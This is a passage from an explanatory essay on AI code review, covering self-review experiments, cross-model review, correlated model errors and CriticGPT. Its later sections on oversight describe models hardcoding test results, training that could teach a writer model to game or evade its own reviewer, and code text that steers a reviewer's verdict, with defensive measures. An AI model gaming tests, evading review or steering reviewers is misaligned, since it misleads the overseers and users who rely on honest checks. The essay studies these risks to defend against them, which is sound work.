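A rating can improve without the reviewer finding anything new. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, counted the defects a model found in different sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each artifact, 150 in all. One error made a business-day counter treat Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed each artifact three times under each of four conditions.

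| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song averaged the F1 scores of the individual reviews, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two. On the ten pieces of code alone, F1 was 40.7 percent in a fresh session and 37.0 percent in the same session.

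Each comparison in an experiment could show a difference by chance, so Song used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons. Only the repeated same-session review was significantly worse than the fresh session that saw only the artifact, with an adjusted p-value of 0.004. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The adjusted values were 0.057 for the fresh session with the request and 0.26 for the single same-session review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) analysed the same reviews together with reviews by models from other developers, for a total of nine comparisons. The repeated review was again the only condition that differed significantly, with an adjusted p-value of 0.011.

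The same-session average F1 of 27.1 percent leaves out one of three runs, which Song excluded because its records could not be verified. Song found that 92 percent of the run's defect descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. The run's F1 was 19.4 percent, well below the other two. Including it would lower the same-session average to 24.5 percent and make the fresh session's advantage significant (p = 0.043). The remaining same-model records also lack the model's raw output, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

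Results also varied widely between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2 percent in the first run, then 25.0 and 23.7 percent in the next two. An earlier version of the paper included only the first run and reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over ordinary same-session review.

The poor result for the repeated review has other possible explanations. In the second review, the model was told to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out defects it had already reported. The fresh-session reviews were also often in English and the same-session ones in Korean. Because the automatic scoring compared keywords with Korean descriptions, this could have put the fresh sessions at a disadvantage, though Song notes that models may also reason better in English. The scoring counted genuine defects that nobody had planted as false alarms, so the low scores are weak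 evidence of how well the model reviews code in general.

Song also compared which planted errors the reviews found. On average, a fresh-session review and a same-session review both found about 60 percent of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap between two fresh-session reviews was lower, at 52 percent, so starting a new conversation did not clearly change which errors the model found.

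This is compatible with the results on self-attribution bias, because a model can give too generous a verdict and still list the defects it notices when a prompt asks for them. Also, the errors were planted rather than made by the model while writing, so the experiment does not measure how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

### Errors that a fresh session does not reveal

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested models as reviewers on mistakes that coding agents had made. Ten models worked on requests taken from the histories of real Python projects, and hidden tests determined whether each result was correct. The researchers paired 109 wrong implementations from each model with correct implementations of the same requests by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, including their own, in a fresh environment where they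 could write and run tests but nothing identified the author.

The reviewing models were right 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. The reviewers had not seen the old conversation and did not know who wrote the code, so neither can explain these failures.

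GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation seems to conflict with this, probably because the mistakes were of different kinds. Khullar and colleagues had the model write each patch in one pass, while the agents in BOBA could test their code and submitted it only when they believed it was finished. The agents had probably fixed their obvious errors by then. For nearly every model, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request, as the change to the refund function did. Pull requests from coding agents are likely to contain such mistakes, so the BOBA result is the better guide to what self-review will miss.

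The agents fixed more of their mistakes when they were told that their code had failed. Without being told, they repaired 8 to 30 percent of the newly failing tests while working on the next request. After a single message that verification had failed, with one chance to repair the code, they fixed 28 to 60 percent. Starting afresh on the same code without the message did not help. For two models studied further, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. Attempting repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of projects in which an agent broke a working test.

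In a preliminary study by Park and Choi (2026), *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent claimed to have improved its work in all 54 rounds, but measurements with simulated users showed no gain or a loss in 56 percent of them. A stronger judge that read the work and the changes also accepted many losses as gains. On another task, where the work itself contained the evidence of success, the judge made no false acceptances. If success depends on something outside the code, such as how customers respond to a new page, neither the model that wrote the code nor a fresh copy of it can confirm success by reading the code.

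### A procedure for self-review

These results support having the writer model review its code under the following conditions:

1. Open a new conversation and put the diff in the user's message. Give the reviewer the repository and the requirement, but leave out the writing history and the writer's assurances. Song's fresh sessions scored higher without the original request, but not significantly so, and a reviewer can't check the code against a rule it hasn't seen.
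2. Ask for specific defects before a verdict, each with an input that would reveal it. Ask also what the old code did that the new code no longer does.
3. Run those inputs, the project's existing tests and some cases that come directly from the requirement. Tests by the writer model are not enough, because in BOBA the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake.
4. Send the writer the failing case itself, such as the two refunds that together exceed the payment. After the repair, run all the tests again.
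5. If the change needs another review, start another new conversation. Asking "Did you miss anything?" in the old one had the worst score in Song's experiment.

Before a team relies on a model to review its own code, the team should test the reviewer on changes the same model wrote, including some with known defects, and present them exactly as it will in daily use. Until then, the team should treat an approval based only on reading the code as weak evidence, even if the reviewer never saw the conversation that produced the code.

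## Whether a different model makes a better reviewer

A fresh session removes the leniency a model shows when it can see that it wrote the code, but the same model may still be unable to recognise its errors. Cross-model review, in which a different model from the one that wrote the code reviews it, could catch some of them. The other model may be better at finding defects in general, or it may be no better overall but miss different ones.

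A team choosing a reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer's ability or its difference from the writer model matters more. If ability matters more, the team should use the best reviewer it can get, even if that is the model that wrote the code. If difference matters more, a model from another developer is worth adding even when it is somewhat weaker.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 as each other's reviewers

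In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer. They used 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, all published after the two models' training data ended. Each model wrote a Python program for every problem, then reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but was not told who had written it. It could not run code, and it had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. That program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

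In the results below, a fix is a failing draft that passed after review, the opposite of a regression.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.19 |
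| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Reviews by either model improved GPT-5.5's drafts, and both improvements remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.001 for Claude's reviews and 0.022 for GPT-5.5's own). Claude's reviews of its own drafts made no overall difference. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, though the evidence for this is weaker (adjusted p = 0.046).

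Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts added 25 cents per problem and produced 21 more passing programs, or about $1.40 per extra passing program. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, each extra passing program cost about 95 cents. For a team that could choose its writer model, switching to Claude was much cheaper than adding a review. Claude's unreviewed drafts cost about 4 cents more per problem than GPT-5.5's, and 23 more of them passed, so each extra passing program cost about 18 cents. No combination of writer and reviewer had a higher pass rate than Claude working alone.

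Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts and submitting Claude's own drafts without review. Their figures support this for contest problems with these two models. The advice to skip review does not carry over to pull requests, where the model writing the code can break something elsewhere in the program.

### What the pairings leave open

The pass rates after review depended almost entirely on the reviewer. When Claude reviewed, 91.4 or 89.7 percent of the programs passed, depending on which model had written the draft. When GPT-5.5 reviewed, 82.8 or 84.5 percent passed. The reviewer wrote the final program, so it could improve a weaker model's draft to its own level or make a stronger model's draft worse.

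This suggests that the reviewer's ability matters, but the experiment can't rule out a benefit from using a different model, because Claude was both stronger and different when it reviewed GPT-5.5. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of which model reviewed which from the gap between the two models. The best available comparison is between the two reviewers of GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures and Claude repaired 26, so most of the gain came from having a second look by either model. The final totals differed by only six programs, and they report no significance test for that difference.

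A direct comparison of the two mixed pairings was inconclusive. On 18 problems, only one pairing produced a passing program. That pairing had Claude as the reviewer in 13 cases and GPT-5.5 in 5 (p = 0.096, or 0.144 after correction). So the study is reasonable evidence that review helped one model's drafts and hurt the other's, but not that a team with both models gets better final programs by having Claude review.

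At least one of the 26 fixes corrected formatting rather than a defect in the code. On problem 3562, GPT-5.5 had written a working program but put formatting marks around it that the test system couldn't read, and Claude removed them. A short script could have done the same. The paper doesn't report how many other fixes were of this kind. If there were several, they would make GPT-5.5 look like a weaker writer than it was and inflate the benefit of both reviewers.

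The regressions are also partly due to the set-up. The reviewer was prompted to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, with no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. On problem 3717, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program's sorted list with a different data structure, and the new version failed. In a normal review, it would have left a comment, and the author could have run the tests on both versions before accepting the change. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change, and telling it to keep the writer's structure when in doubt.

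One result supports using a different model as the reviewer. Claude's drafts failed on ten problems, and GPT-5.5 repaired three of them, as many as Claude did. A weaker model can evidently help improve a stronger one's code if the team can reject its bad edits, for example with the test-based filter that Jin and Chen used against overcorrection. Ten failures are too few to estimate how much a weaker model helps.

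The result needs repeating with later models and with changes to real codebases. Xiang and colleagues tested only one pair of models and expect new releases to change the numbers. Other tests of cross-model code review used different designs and slightly older models, so they are not replications.

### A cross-model reviewer in a product

GitHub (2026) has built cross-model review into the command-line version of its coding agent, Copilot. The feature, called Rubber Duck, uses a GPT model to check the work when Claude runs the session, and a Claude model when GPT does. It can criticise a plan before the agent writes code, and can criticise tests before the agent runs them. GitHub expects the largest benefit at the planning stage, because an early mistake affects everything built on it.

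For the launch, GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult tasks from open-source projects. The pair closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. On tasks that involved at least three files and normally took 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8 percent higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, the critic flagged new code that had stopped storing a value that three other files still read. Breaking existing behaviour in this way was also the most common failure among the coding agents Cuadron and Gupta studied.

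The announcement does not report how well Sonnet would have done with another Sonnet as critic, or how GPT-5.4 scored alone. The gain could therefore come from using a different model as critic, from GPT-5.4's ability, or simply from the extra review. GitHub was also testing its own product. Its examples are useful evidence that a second model can catch serious mistakes across several files, but the 74.7 percent figure does little to explain the gain.

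### What two reviewers find together

Song's experiment does include the missing control. Three outside reviewers and Claude Opus 4.6 itself all reviewed Opus's code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. The table gives F1 for reviews in a fresh session where the reviewer saw only the artifact.

| Reviewer | All artifacts | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
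| Claude Opus 4.6 (the writer model) | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27.0 percent overall. None of the outside reviewers differed significantly from Opus. Opus did best on code, even though it had written the code and planted the errors. When GPT-5.4 also received the original request, it came closer to Opus, at 37.2 percent. It found slightly more of the errors in the code than Opus (40.0 against 36.7 percent) but raised more false alarms, with a precision of 35.6 against 46.9 percent. Song suggests that a model understands its own programming patterns better than an outsider does, but this is a guess. The code results come from only ten programs and were not tested for significance.

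Two reviewers with similar scores may still be worth combining if they find different errors. In the first run, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Adding 56 and 64 counts those 35 twice, so the number that at least one of them found is:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

That is 57 percent of the errors, compared with 37 percent for Opus alone and 43 percent for GPT-5.4 alone. The next step is to work out what independent reviewers would have achieved. If Opus's success on an error told us nothing about GPT-5.4's, GPT-5.4 would find the same share of Opus's 56 errors as of all 150:

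expected in common = 56 × 64 ÷ 150 ≈ 24

expected total = 56 + 64 − 24 = 96

The number of defects both reviewers found was 11 higher than independence predicts, so together they found 11 fewer defects and missed 65 instead of about 54. When two reviewers make the same mistakes more often than independent reviewers would, those mistakes are called correlated errors. Similar training isn't the only possible cause, since some defects are harder than others for everyone to find.

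A team that already uses one reviewer needs to know how many of the remaining defects a second would find. GPT-5.4 found 43 percent of all the errors but only 31 percent (29 of 94) of those Opus had missed. A reviewer's overall recall therefore overstates what it adds as a second reviewer. The tendency of reviewers to miss the same errors also distorts any estimate of unseen defects based on the overlap between two reviews.

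### More ability or more variety

The natural control for a mixed pair is two reviews by the same model, and the result depends on which model. The mixed pair found 85 errors, significantly more than the 64 found by two fresh-session Opus reviews together (adjusted p = 0.006). Its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews is less certain. On the 29 artifacts for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. Song's confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 2 percentage points for the mixed pair to a gain of 10.

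Replacing both Opus reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews raised coverage from about 43 to 52 percent, and using one review from each model raised it to about 57 percent. In these figures, GPT-5.4's greater ability accounts for roughly two thirds of the total improvement, and the remaining third could be due to chance. But the mixed pair did at least as well as two GPT-5.4 reviews even though Opus was the weaker reviewer overall, so variety may have made up for the lost ability.

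The headline comparison favors the mixed pair because it includes Opus's best run, while any pair of Opus reviews must include a worse one. Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs. Across the available combinations, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 percent of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30 to 43 percent. Mixed pairs still found more, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

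Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total to only 87. Someone would still have had to read Gemini's other findings, fewer than a third of which matched a planted error.

Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. Song attributed 187 of their 1,995 false findings to such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the writer model's work did not exist. In a pull request, a reviewer might say this about a library function newer than its training data, and running the code would settle the question at once. The outside reviewers also labelled 55 percent of their false findings major or critical, compared with 28 percent for Opus, so the label is a poor guide to which comments to check. These figures are rough, because Song identified the knowledge gaps by keyword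 and the scoring treated genuine defects as false alarms if they had not been planted.

Several other features of the study limit how far anyone should rely on these numbers:

- Song is the sole author, and nobody has audited the automatic matching of findings to errors by hand. A finding that names the right line counts as a match even if it describes a different problem.
- Opus wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English, so the matching with Korean keywords may have undercounted what it found.
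- GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, though this doesn't prove that it had no access to them.
- Two thirds of the errors were in tutorials and scripts. The 85 errors do not tell a team how much of its code's defects two reviewers would cover.

Song also recalculated the comparison on ReaLMistake, an older public collection of model responses with known errors. There, the mixed pair's recall was only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of two same-model reviews, and the confidence interval included zero. This doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't overturn it either, because the models were from early 2024 and the task was to judge whole responses.

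### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice questions because each has several wrong answers. If two models both missed a four-option question and chose among the wrong answers at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong picked the same answer about 60 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

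Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

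Shared errors matter for review because a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the writer will approve it. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for models from the grader's own provider.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

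similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each give the right verdict on 80 of 100 changes. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 64 changes and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they instead agree on 84, they are both wrong on 12. Their similarity is then (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, but this simple version is enough for yes-or-no verdicts.

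Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 to 41 percent. A separate comparison of 130 models found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If that trend continued, review by another company's model would become less useful as code became harder for people to check.

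### Whether this holds for code

Both of those studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the overlap was greater still on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size.

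They also measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of voting. When three programs vote on each output, the vote corrects a mistake that only one of them makes. Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups that included different models achieved 44 percent. With five programs, the figures were 24 and 44 percent. Varying the prompt made little difference, so a team that wants variety will probably gain more by changing the model than by rewording the prompt.

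The absolute gain was small. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent on average. The best pairing of models reached 97 percent, but the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reached 98 percent on its own. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that many failures that looked different had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

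In this experiment, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, which is the opposite of the trend in the multiple-choice studies. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the strong models avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The studies also measure different things, since the multiple-choice studies look at whether models choose the same wrong answer and this experiment looked at whether they fail the same test. The researchers did not include the largest models available, so it is unclear whether the best current models are becoming more alike in the defects they write.

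*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared human-written programs, model-written programs and mixtures of the two. It found that failures remained correlated, and that the benefit of combining programs varied with the specification, the programming language and how the models generated the code. According to Nogueira and colleagues, Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that separate human teams also wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs, partly because the teams read ambiguous requirements in the same way.

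These experiments are only indirect evidence about review because they concern errors in writing code, and a model may notice a mistake when reading that it would make when writing. Cuadron and Gupta's results are more direct. Each of their ten models reviewed the work of all ten, so nine tenths of the reviews were of another model's work, yet the verdicts were on average barely better than chance. Changing the reviewer does not help with defects that none of the available models can recognise.

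### When a different verifier helps

The broadest support for using a different model as the reviewer comes from outside programming. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. One model answered a question and another judged whether the answer was right. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the second accepted an answer. For example, if 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, and 75 percent of the answers its verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

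Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more when another model from the same family verified them, and most when the verifier came from a different family. The gain fell as the two models' answers became more similar. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

Ability probably explains part of this too. When a strong model checks answers from other families, some come from weaker models and have more room for improvement than its own. Lu and colleagues also suggest that self-verification brings small gains because newer models already check themselves as they work. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families. Xiang and colleagues propose a similar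 explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which gained nothing from reviewing its own work. It took 86 seconds to write a program, while GPT-5.5 took 39.

The value of a second review would then depend on what the writer has already checked. A model that does little verification leaves errors that almost any competent reviewer can find, including the same model. After a thorough check, the remaining errors are mostly ones that the writer can't detect, so a different model is in principle more useful. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the different model was too weak to have this advantage, and it broke more programs than it repaired.

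### Choosing and combining reviewers

The evidence suggests that a reviewer's ability matters more than its difference from other models. Pass rates varied with the reviewer in one experiment, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped less with Opus than GPT-5.4 did, but it found fewer errors than either. Difference had smaller effects, though they were mostly positive, including better results from mixed groups on code and from unrelated verifiers on other tasks. This favors starting with the model that finds the most defects in the writer model's code, and choosing a different developer's model when two candidates are about equally good.

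When the strongest available model wrote the code, a second review can come from that model or from a weaker one. The weaker model should write comments, each with an input on which the code fails, and never replace the draft directly. If GPT-5.5 had worked this way on problem 3717, it would have had to produce a failing input for a program that passed all the tests.

A team with several reviewers can require them to agree before it accepts a reported defect. This reduces false alarms but discards most of what a second model adds. In Song's first run, Opus and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them, and requiring both to report an error would have discarded the 50 that only one of them found.

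Majority votes have a similar weakness when errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. Code review has the advantage that some claims can be tested instead of voted on. For example, anyone can run two refunds to check a claim that their total can exceed the customer's payment.

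To compare candidates, a team can reuse the changes with known defects on which it tested self-review. It should run its current reviewer twice and each candidate once, all in fresh sessions with the same requirement and repository. It should then count how many of the defects missed by the first review each later review finds, and how many false alarms each raises. In Song's first run, Opus found 56 errors. GPT-5.4 found 29 that Opus had missed, while a second Opus review found 8 that the first had missed. Running the current reviewer twice keeps the team from crediting a new model with gains that repetition alone could provide. The team should repeat the comparison whenever it changes its writer or reviewer, and it can't assume a good result will hold if the two models swap roles. With Claude and GPT-5.5, swapping roles turned a gain of 21 programs into a loss of 10.

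## Model review as oversight of the model that wrote the code

OpenAI and Anthropic use model review to catch both careless mistakes and code that serves a goal nobody asked for. Catching the second kind of problem is much harder, so a reviewer that finds careless mistakes may still miss it.

### When code serves the wrong aim

The simplest case is code that passes its tests without solving the problem. The agent that changed the delivery charge had two tests to pass, one with an order of 40 euros and one with an order of 60. This function passes both:

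```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total == 60:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Anthropic saw test hardcoding in Claude Sonnet 3.7 after releasing it. A model that hardcodes tests writes code that returns the results the tests expect without solving the general problem. In a shop's checkout code, for example, a customer who spends 70 euros can still be charged for delivery when the order should qualify for free delivery.

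A model can write such code without intending to deceive. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so if the checks used in training accept false solutions, the model learns to produce more of them. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI worry that the same could happen with review, and they watch for signs that a model has learned to "subtly game or avoid its own checks".

A reviewer's past recall may not predict its future recall. Suppose a reviewer finds 90 of 100 careless defects. If new defects are of the same kinds, it will miss about a tenth of them too. But if training has favoured code that gets past this reviewer, the new defects will mostly be of the kinds it misses. Its recall on them could be close to zero, even though it would still find 90 percent of the old set.

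The writer's own tests and explanations also become weaker evidence, because the same training shaped them. The reviewer has to check whether the change does what was requested and whether it does anything else. For the refund function, the request was for clearer error messages, so any change to the amount staff can refund is suspect. The reviewer can object to it without deciding whether it was a mistake or something worse.

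### Four conditions for relying on an approval

Another model's approval is evidence that a change is safe only under these conditions:

1. The reviewer is able enough to recognise the problem.
2. It fails on different cases from the writer.
3. The text it reads cannot steer its verdict.
4. Someone acts on its findings.

An approval can be worthless if even one of them fails. A brilliant reviewer prevents nothing if nobody reads its comments, for example.

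### CriticGPT

OpenAI ran an early test of a model's ability to review code. The company trained ChatGPT partly on ratings by paid contractors, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a contractor overlooks a bug and rates the answer highly, training rewards the bug. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write comments that would help contractors judge ChatGPT's code. They describe this as scalable oversight, which means using models to help people evaluate output they could not reliably evaluate alone.

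To produce training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The researchers gave them a critic model to test the bugs on and asked them to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a separate model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

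They tested the critics on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. These contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing the source preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63 percent of cases with natural bugs and in more than 80 percent of cases with inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular libraries and some bugs were very hard. The researchers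 are sure that some people could have done better than the models.

The models also invented more bugs than people did and made more trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and selected the one with the highest score:

score = predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. The researchers did not know which balance between real and false bugs would produce the best training data.

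Contractors also worked together with the model. Each started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add new ones. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than the model working alone. They invented fewer bugs than the model did alone. Contractors deleted comments much more readily than they added them.

The study's main weakness as evidence about oversight is that people had already noticed every natural bug in it, so it can't show how well a critic finds errors that people overlook. A further test comes closer to this, in which CriticGPT read answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, another contractor checked the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24 percent of cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques,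 a second contractor rated only 6 percent of the answers rated flawless that poorly. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

The programs were also short, and CriticGPT could not look through a repository. Trębacz worked on both CriticGPT and OpenAI's later reviewer, and her team writes that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use.

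### Later reviewers, and writers stronger than their reviewer

Newer reviewers work on whole codebases. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That would have been a real improvement, since all of those bugs had reached customers, but the estimate doesn't cover false alarms. Reviewers did barely better than chance in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where coding agents had tested their own work before submitting it.

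Finding a capable enough reviewer is especially hard when a company's most capable model writes the code, because all the company's other models are weaker. A weaker reviewer can still be useful if checking code is easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. For instance, someone who couldn't build a payment system might still think to test whether the same order can be refunded twice.

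The evidence that a model can oversee the model that wrote the code is mixed. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repaired some of the stronger Claude model's programs but broke more. OpenAI found that cutting the reviewer's compute reduced recall faster on Codex's code than on people's, so the advantage of checking over writing may be smaller for model-written code. Training a model to review can partly make up for lower ability. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without such training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

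Anthropic has also studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored results from 0 percent, the weak model's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and the experiment did not involve reviewing code, so it only weakly supports relying on weaker reviewers.

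### Writers and reviewers from the same model

At OpenAI, the Codex writer and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues expect both to improve together. That would make the reviewer more capable, but its errors would still be likely to correlate with the writer's. If training has given the writer an unintended aim, a reviewer built from the same model may also find nothing wrong with the resulting code.

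Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly measure whether Codex is learning to evade its reviewer, so they compare how often the reviewer raises issues that lead to a change in pull requests written by Codex and in those written by people. They find the reviewer similarly effective on both, and take this as a sign that oversight is not meaningfully weaker.

This comparison can't settle the question, because the reviewer would raise fewer issues whether Codex learned to write defects that the reviewer doesn't notice or just wrote better code. To tell these apart, someone would have to look for defects in approved changes by other means, such as new tests or an unrelated model.

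OpenAI separates the checks that score a model's code during training from the reviewer that developers use. This separation is useful for oversight as long as the model that writes the code never trains against the reviewer that will later judge it.

### Reviewed code as untrusted input

A reviewer model reads the code, its comments and the pull request's description as text, just as it reads its own instructions. The model that wrote the code controls much of that text, so a team should treat a change under review as untrusted input, the way a careful programmer treats whatever a stranger types into a web form.

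Current models don't meet the condition that this text cannot steer their verdicts. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, one unsupported sentence about an expert's opinion overturned many correct verdicts, and none of the remedies tested prevented this completely. The sentence was generic, so a change written by a determined author could do more damage.

Teams can limit the damage even though they can't remove the weakness:

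- Take the requirement and the reviewer's instructions from somewhere the writer cannot edit. If a pull request changes the `REVIEW.md` file that guides Anthropic's reviewer, a person should approve that change.
- Run the proposed code in a sandbox that holds no passwords and has no access to live systems. A reviewer that runs code will run whatever the writer put there.
- Let the reviewer comment on changes but not merge them.
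- Rely on results that anyone can reproduce, such as a test that fails, more than on the reviewer's opinion.

### The maintainer who refused

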